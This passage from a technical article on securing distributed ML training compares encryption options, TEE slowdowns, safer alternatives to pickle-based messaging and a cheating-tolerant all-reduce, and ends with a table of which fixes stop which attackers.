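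RDMA is harder to protect. Some network cards can encrypt RDMA over Ethernet with IPsec in hardware. On InfiniBand, partitions and remote keys restrict who can exchange data but do not encrypt it.

### Trusted execution environments and the price of encryption

The trusted execution environment (TEE) is the most complete form of encryption and has the most alarming measurements. It is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have one. Data is readable only inside the CPU and GPU packages, and the hardware or driver has to encrypt it whenever it crosses between them. TEEs are meant to protect a customer from the cloud provider, or from an intruder who controls the provider's software and can even tap the wires between chips.

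Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, measured how much GPU trusted execution environments (TEEs) slow ordinary PyTorch training. On four GPUs, each training step took 8.68 times as long on average across their benchmarks, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, the largest slowdown. At those rates, a ten-day run would take about 87 days on average, or about 416 days for GPT-2-XL.

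Most of the delay came from the number of messages. A ring all-reduce takes two rounds of sending with two GPUs and six with four. In each round, every GPU has to encrypt what it sends, attach a tag that reveals tampering, and then decrypt and check what it receives. Computing the tag is slow on a GPU because each piece depends on the one before. PyTorch increases the number of messages by splitting the gradients into many small groups, so that it can send some while still computing others. This overlap normally hides communication time, but here each extra message adds time for encryption and checking.

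When Lee and colleagues raised `bucket_cap_mb`, which controls how much gradient data PyTorch groups together before sending, the slowdown for GPT-2-XL fell to 3.03 times. Such a large gain from changing one setting suggests that anyone who turns on encryption should retune the job before deciding that it is too slow, though a threefold slowdown is still far too much for most teams.

These figures may not apply to newer hardware. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at nearly full speed. A user later reported that eight-GPU Blackwell systems worked in this mode. Neither post included measurements of training speed.

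The figures also don't measure how much TLS slows traffic between machines, since they concern links between chips. NVIDIA's setup guide gives no speed for NCCL's encryption, but the slowdown for Iyer's job can be roughly estimated. At four bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 3.6 GB, and each of the two ranks sends about that much every time they synchronize. If they synchronized once per step and one processor core encrypted 2 GB per second, encryption would take 1.8 seconds per step. The average step took 63.4 seconds, so the job would run about 3% slower even if encryption didn't overlap with other work. On a cluster that sent the same amount in a one-second step, the same encryption would nearly triple the step time.

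So the performance argument holds for some jobs and not for others, and a two-machine laboratory has little reason to accept it.

A TEE also does little to protect an open port. It keeps out the cloud provider, but if a process inside it unpickles unauthenticated messages, anyone who can reach the port can run code inside the TEE, next to the decrypted weights.

### Limiting what a message can do

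The remaining fixes assume that a hostile peer has got in. For RPC, the obvious fix is a list of permitted functions, which the receiving worker has to enforce during unpickling. If worker 1 checked a request only after loading it, it might approve a call to the harmless `min` after one of the arguments had already made the loader call another function.

PyTorch has a restricted loader of this kind for saved models and has used it by default since version 2.6. Such loaders are hard to get right. A flaw in earlier versions, CVE-2025-32434, let a malicious file run code despite the restriction.

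A cleaner design would avoid pickle. Each worker would keep a table of the functions it is allowed to run, and a request would contain a function's name from that table and plain data. This is close to how gRPC programs work, but it would require the extra code that PyTorch RPC makes unnecessary.

Even then, somebody has to check the list for functions that an attacker could misuse. Training needs a function that saves a checkpoint to a given path, but that function can also overwrite any file the process has permission to write to. TensorFlow's file operations pose the same problem.

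Where a port only carries data, removing pickle is easier and probably gives the most protection for the effort of any of these fixes. LMCache's developers did it within about nine days. Teams that use PyTorch's object collectives to share settings or evaluation scores could get the same result by sending JSON text as a byte array, with a few extra lines of code. A plain format doesn't prevent false gradients or overwritten keys, but it keeps an intruder on one rank from running code on the other seven.

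### Training with participants who may cheat

The other ranks can limit what a hostile rank does to the model. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2022) presents an all-reduce for volunteers who train a model together over the internet and have no reason to trust each other.

One replaces the mean with an average that limits the pull of any single contribution. In the case of a single weight, the result is the number *x* that satisfies

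Σ (*g*ᵢ − *x*) · min(1, τ / |*g*ᵢ − *x*|) = 0

where *g*ᵢ is the gradient from rank *i* and τ is the limit. Each gradient pulls *x* towards itself, but never with a force greater than τ. Take the earlier example, in which seven ranks send 0.1 and an attacker sends 100. The ordinary mean was 12.59. With τ = 0.1, the attacker's pull counts as 0.1, and *x* comes out at about 0.114.

The limit does not stop the patient attacker who sends 0.18. That value is within the limit, so *x* is 0.11, the same as with an ordinary mean. Random inspections deal with this case. Before the ranks average their gradients, each publishes a hash of its own gradients, a short fingerprint that commits it to those numbers. After the step, the ranks jointly draw a random number that none of them can predict or control, and use it to choose some ranks to recompute the gradients of others. A rank caught cheating is banned,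 as is one that makes a false accusation.

With eight ranks and one inspection per step, a rank that cheats at every step has roughly a one-in-eight chance of being caught each time. Its chance of going uncaught for 50 steps is about 0.1%, and the slow drift calculated earlier took thousands of steps.

The extra communication grows with the square of the number of ranks but not with the size of the model, so it is negligible for eight ranks and a billion parameters. Inspections add more overhead, because an inspector skips its own work to redo another rank's. With one inspector among eight ranks, this uses up to an eighth of the job's computing power. The ranks must also be able to reproduce each other's gradients exactly, which can be difficult when they use different GPUs.

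Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on a small image classifier and then on ALBERT-large, a language model, with almost half of the participants hostile. The method needs an honest majority, and every rank must have access to all the training data, so hospitals that join a federated job to avoid sharing their records cannot use it.

An honest majority is also harder to assume in a company's cluster than among volunteers, because the ranks of one job normally run identical software and an attacker who gets into one can probably get into the rest. The method protects only what the model learns. Every participant receives the weights, so a hostile rank can copy the model without sending any false data.

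### The fixes against three attackers

The table shows what each fix would stop on its own if the operator set it up correctly. "Another tenant" means someone running programs on the cluster's network but not on the job's machines. A "compromised rank" is a legitimate process that an attacker has taken over, along with any keys it holds.

| Fix | Stranger on the internet | Another tenant | Compromised rank |
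|---|---|---|---|
| Listening only on a private interface | Stopped | Not stopped if on the same private network | Not stopped |
| Firewall or network policy for each job | Stopped | Stopped on TCP ports | Not stopped |
| Separate network partition | Stopped on that network | Stopped, including over RDMA | Not stopped |
| Job key with a challenge and reply | Stopped on ports that check it | Stopped on ports that check it, but can still read or alter any traffic they can intercept | Not stopped |
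| Mutual TLS | Stopped | Stopped, including from reading or altering TCP traffic | Can't pose as another rank |
| NCCL's TLS with a job key | Can't join collective operations | Can't join; may still read gradients sent over RDMA | Not stopped |
| WireGuard or IPsec, with other connections blocked | Stopped | Stopped, though RDMA may need separate protection | Not stopped |
| Trusted execution environment | Not stopped at an open port | Not stopped at an open port | Not stopped |
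| Function list applied during unpickling | Can call only listed functions | Can call only listed functions | Can call only listed functions on other ranks |
| Data format that can't carry code | Can't run code through messages; can still send false data | The same | The same |
| Training that tolerates cheating | Limited effect on the model if they join | Limited effect on the model if they join | Limited effect on the model; can still copy it |
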